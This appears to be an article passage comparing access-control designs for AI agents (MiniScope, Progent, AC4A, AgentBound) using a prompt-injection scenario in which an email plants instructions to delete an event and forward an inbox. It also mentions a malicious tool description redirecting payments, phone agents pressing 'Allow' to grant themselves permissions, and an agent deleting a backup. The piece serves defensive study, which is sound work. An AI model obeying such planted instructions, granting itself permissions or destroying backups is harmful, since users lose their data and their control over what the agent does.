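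Yue's instruction was just text for the model to read. Pirch and colleagues point out that written security guidance in such agents only steers the model, so later text can override it. If she had given the agent read-only access to her mail, the mail service would have refused every deletion, even after the agent lost the instruction. She would still have received the suggestions she asked for, and could have granted permission to delete after reading them.

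Where the software checks a rule also matters. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents of this type they examined controlled file access at the same privilege level as they processed incoming text. An attacker who takes over the text processing may therefore be able to bypass the file check too. Operating systems usually avoid this by running the check in a more privileged part of the system.

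### One request under four systems

Read-only access suited Yue's request because she wanted nothing changed. But many requests need only part of a permission category, such as sending one message to one person. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common software for building agents and found that, by default, the software controls which tools an agent has but doesn't authorize each call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that permissions should also cover a call's inputs, how much data the call returns, and what an agent may pass on to its sub-agents.

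Suppose a user asks an agent to find Dana's email about lunch on October 16, 2026, and add the lunch to the calendar. The email contains a planted instruction to delete an event on October 20 and forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Four recent systems would handle this differently.

MiniScope, from Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, uses the permissions that online services already offer to outside programs. The agent submits a plan: search the mail, read one message and create an event. MiniScope then looks for the cheapest set of permissions *S* that covers every call in the plan, minimizing

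Σ *c*(*s*) for all *s* in *S*

where *c*(*s*) is the number of functions that permission *s* allows. It might ask the user for read-only mail access and permission to edit events. If the agent later tries to forward the inbox, it needs a new permission, so MiniScope asks again. But Google's permission to add events also covers deleting them, so the deletion on October 20 goes through.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks both the tool an agent calls and the inputs it gives that tool. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules for it, such as "allow searches for mail from Dana" and "allow new events on October 16". Ordinary software then compares each call with the rules and blocks any call they don't allow. Neither the deletion nor the forwarding matches a rule, so Progent blocks both.

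*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) defines a permission as an action plus a resource, with resources arranged in a hierarchy. For example, the user could allow the agent to "create" on Year(2026)::Month(October)::Day(16). When the agent makes a call, AC4A works out what access the call needs and allows it only if the user has granted all of that access. AC4A would therefore block the agent from deleting the event on October 20, which needs "write" access for that day.

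AgentBound restricts the MCP server that provides the tools. Each server comes with a manifest, modeled on Android's, that lists capabilities such as reading files or using the network. The user approves particular folders and addresses, and a container enforces those limits. A calendar server that may contact only Google can't secretly send data elsewhere. But it can delete events as well as add them, because both requests go to Google. A mail server with the same restriction could also forward the inbox.

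If the user grants only what the request needs, and Progent's model writes suitably narrow rules, the results are:

| System | Add the lunch | Delete the other event | Forward the inbox | Calendar server's own code contacts a strange address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | Allows | Allows | Asks the user | Doesn't check |
| Progent | Allows | Blocks | Blocks | Doesn't check |
| AC4A | Allows | Blocks | Blocks | Doesn't check |
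| AgentBound | Allows | Allows | Allows | Blocks |

AgentBound complements the other three, since it is meant to contain a faulty or malicious server, which they can't see inside.

### Measured protection and cost

Progent has the best evidence on attacks. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the success rate was 70.3% without it and 3.9% with it. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. They also tested a coarser defense, in which a model selects whole tools for each task and removes the rest. With this defense, more attacks succeeded and agents completed fewer tasks, because it either removed a tool the task needed or left the tool available for any purpose. The comparison is direct evidence that rules about a tool's inputs can improve on rules about whole tools.

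The 1.0% needs some explanation, though. Some requests can't be turned into complete rules at the start. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's to-do email says. The first rules allow only a search for that email. After reading it, the model proposes adding tools for reading other mail and posting to Slack. Progent applies a change automatically if the new rules allow nothing that the old ones didn't:

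calls allowed by the new rules ⊆ calls allowed by the old rules

Any change that adds permissions needs approval, so a planted instruction can't silently expand what the agent may do. But in the main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The low attack rate is therefore evidence that the model usually wrote good rules, but little evidence that the approval requirement works. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) had raised the concern that hostile text could loosen the rules. Attacks designed to do this succeeded only slightly more often than ordinary ones.

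No attack succeeded when a person approved the rules, but this result assumes a security-conscious person who rejects malicious recipients. Most of Anthropic's 1,053 testers failed to reject dangerous commands. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, though, so a real user would have fewer decisions to get tired of.

Zhu and colleagues measured how small MiniScope's permission sets were, how much delay it added (1% to 6%) and how often it asked the user, but not how many attacks it stopped or how many tasks agents completed. In simulations of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the kind of user. They also used it to check the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services and found that six had more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, was advertised as read-only but had permission to change and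 delete mail.

MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions for the agent's plan, which may differ from what the user asked for. If the plan includes an unnecessary deletion, the set will include permission to delete, and the user has to notice the mistake. MiniScope's scoring formula also counts functions without considering how dangerous they are, so a permission with one destructive function scores lower than one with ten harmless ones. Zhu and colleagues allow for other formulas. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that they don't discuss whether more than one set can have the lowest score.

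Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped the attacks from eight and some of those from a ninth. One attack it missed came from a time-telling server whose description included an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency payments made with a different tool. The container added less than a millisecond to typical operations, but the researchers didn't measure completed tasks. Of 296 popular servers, 83% needed outgoing network access, so a "network" category would do little to separate safe servers from dangerous ones. Most of the protection has to come from limiting which addresses a server can reach.

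Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A with two case studies, a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking. These can show that the design works, but not how often it would prevent harm. Sharma and Grossman call access control "necessary but insufficient" and give the example of an agent that is allowed to read only this week's calendar but can infer next week's events from those marked "weekly".

### More labels mean more decisions

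Splitting a category can't increase the smallest possible number of errors. If a category of *n* actions is divided into parts, and the user picks the best fixed rule for each, then

Σ *n*ᵢ · min(*p*ᵢ, 1 − *p*ᵢ) ≤ *n* · min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

where part *i* contains *n*ᵢ actions and a share *p*ᵢ of them is harmful. But each extra part requires another decision, and later splits usually gain less. In the earlier example of 1,000 messages, separating internal from external mail reduced the loss from 200*B* to 80*B*, where *B* is the cost of blocking a good message. That one extra rule saved 120*B*. Now suppose the external mail goes to 50 people, and all 20 harmful messages go to two of them who should never receive anything. A rule for each person would eliminate the remaining loss, but it would take 49 more decisions and save only about 1.6*B* per decision. The user would also have to know which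 two people to block.

In a simulation with a language model playing the user, asking about each function separately required four times as many confirmations as asking about MiniScope's groups of functions. Zhu and colleagues therefore kept MiniScope's permissions fairly coarse, although the system could be extended to limit a permission to a single Slack channel.

Android shows that users can struggle to understand long lists of permissions. Version 2.2 had 134 of them, and most people in the study by Felt and colleagues couldn't explain the ones their own apps used or tell what an app was unable to do. Agents could easily make this worse, since the ten services that Zhu and colleagues studied have 208 permissions in total, including 84 for Slack.

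Software such as Progent can write detailed rules so that users don't have to, but the rules may be too narrow. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) found that strict permissions for individual calls can block legitimate variations in a tool's inputs. In the lunch example, a rule that allows new events only on October 16 would block the agent if Dana's latest email had moved the lunch to the 17th. The block would be a mistake if the user wanted the new date, but useful if an attacker had written the email.

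Finer rules also don't catch harm that depends on a sequence of actions. Suppose the agent may read Dana's email and create events on a calendar the user shares with colleagues. It could copy a private paragraph from the email into an event's description. Each call would follow its rule, and the user would have approved the tools and the date. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* reports the same limitation for sensitive content sent to an allowed destination. Catching such leaks requires information-flow control or another way to track where the text came from.

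### Permission from an action the user already takes

Some finer permissions need no extra decision from the user. In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues proposed inferring permission from what the user is already doing. An app that needs the camera would include a camera button supplied by the operating system. Pressing the button to take a picture would also give the app access to the camera. The app can't press the button itself or disguise it as something else.

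Unlike ordinary prompts, this doesn't require the user to interpret a label or stop to answer a question, and it makes clear what the access is for and when the user wanted it. Similarly, when someone uses a file picker to attach a photo to a message, the app can receive that photo without access to the rest of the library.

The idea is harder to apply to agents, because people use them to avoid performing each action themselves. The closest equivalent is what the user selects while making the request. If a user attaches a file and picks a recipient from an address book, software can limit the agent to that file and that recipient without using a model to interpret the request. If the user instead types a request in ordinary language, like "send the figures to the auditor", the software has to work out which figures and which auditor the user means.

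An agent that operates a phone or computer through its screen can press the camera button too, so a press no longer proves that the user wanted a picture. The operating system would have to distinguish the user's touch from the agent's. Otherwise, the agent would be granting itself permissions, as the phone agents did when they pressed "Allow".

### Low effort, formal rules and predictable enforcement

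Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems for three qualities. Twelve required little effort from users, eleven based their rules on formal methods, and twelve enforced their rules deterministically, without relying on a model at run time to determine whether an action breaks a rule. None fully combined all three. Five combined low effort with deterministic enforcement, and two combined low effort with formal rules.

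The five commercial agents tested largely lacked these qualities. Four asked users for approval at least some of the time, which demands a lot of effort from them. When they didn't ask, the agents mostly relied on automatic decisions that users couldn't see or control well. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no way to set permissions for its remote browser, and it used Gmail there without the approvals that ordinary ChatGPT required.

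Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change their minds about permissions. The commercial products did better, but Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, kept access to a folder in old sessions, and Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw that access within the app.

The review compares designs, so it can't show which ones prevent the most harm. It also counts asking the user each time as deterministic enforcement, and software can correctly carry out an approval that the user gave by mistake.

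A system may be able to combine all three qualities without solving the underlying problem. Michael and Roesner class Progent as a system whose users write the rules, but in its current version a model writes them. The rules have a precise mathematical meaning and ordinary software enforces them, so Progent arguably has all three qualities. But if the model writes rules that don't match the user's request, Progent will still enforce them exactly. Reducing the user's effort means that something else has to infer what the user wanted, and formal methods can't check that inference unless someone has already stated the user's intent precisely.

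### Undo and recovery

Permissions act before an action runs, but software can also limit the damage afterward. Common methods include trash folders, version histories and regular backups. Suppose an undetected or permanent mistake costs *L*, restoring the original costs *r*, and the user notices and can reverse a share *u* of mistakes. The average cost of a mistake is then

*ur* + (1 − *u*)*L*

If *L* is 100, *r* is 5 and *u* is 0.8, the average falls from 100 to 24. Most of what remains comes from mistakes that nobody notices in time or that can't be reversed. For example, a trash folder that empties after 30 days doesn't help someone who notices a missing document months later.

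Recovery is useful where permission categories are weakest, because nobody has to predict which edit or deletion will be harmful. A programmer can let an agent change any file in a project and later restore the ones it damaged. This makes broad permissions less risky, at least for files in the version history.

However, the backups must be stored where the agent can't delete them, either outside its sandbox or under an account it can't use. In the folder-tidying test by Qu and colleagues, the agent removed a backup from a folder it could change. Backups also need to be recent, because with one backup a day, a deletion at a random time destroys half a day's changes on average.

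Hard limits can confine an agent's mistakes to places where they can be undone. Caper does this by cutting off the network during its trial runs. Outside such limits, recovery often means repairing the consequences of a mistake instead of restoring the original state. For example, the owner of a leaked password can't take it back but can replace it before someone uses it.
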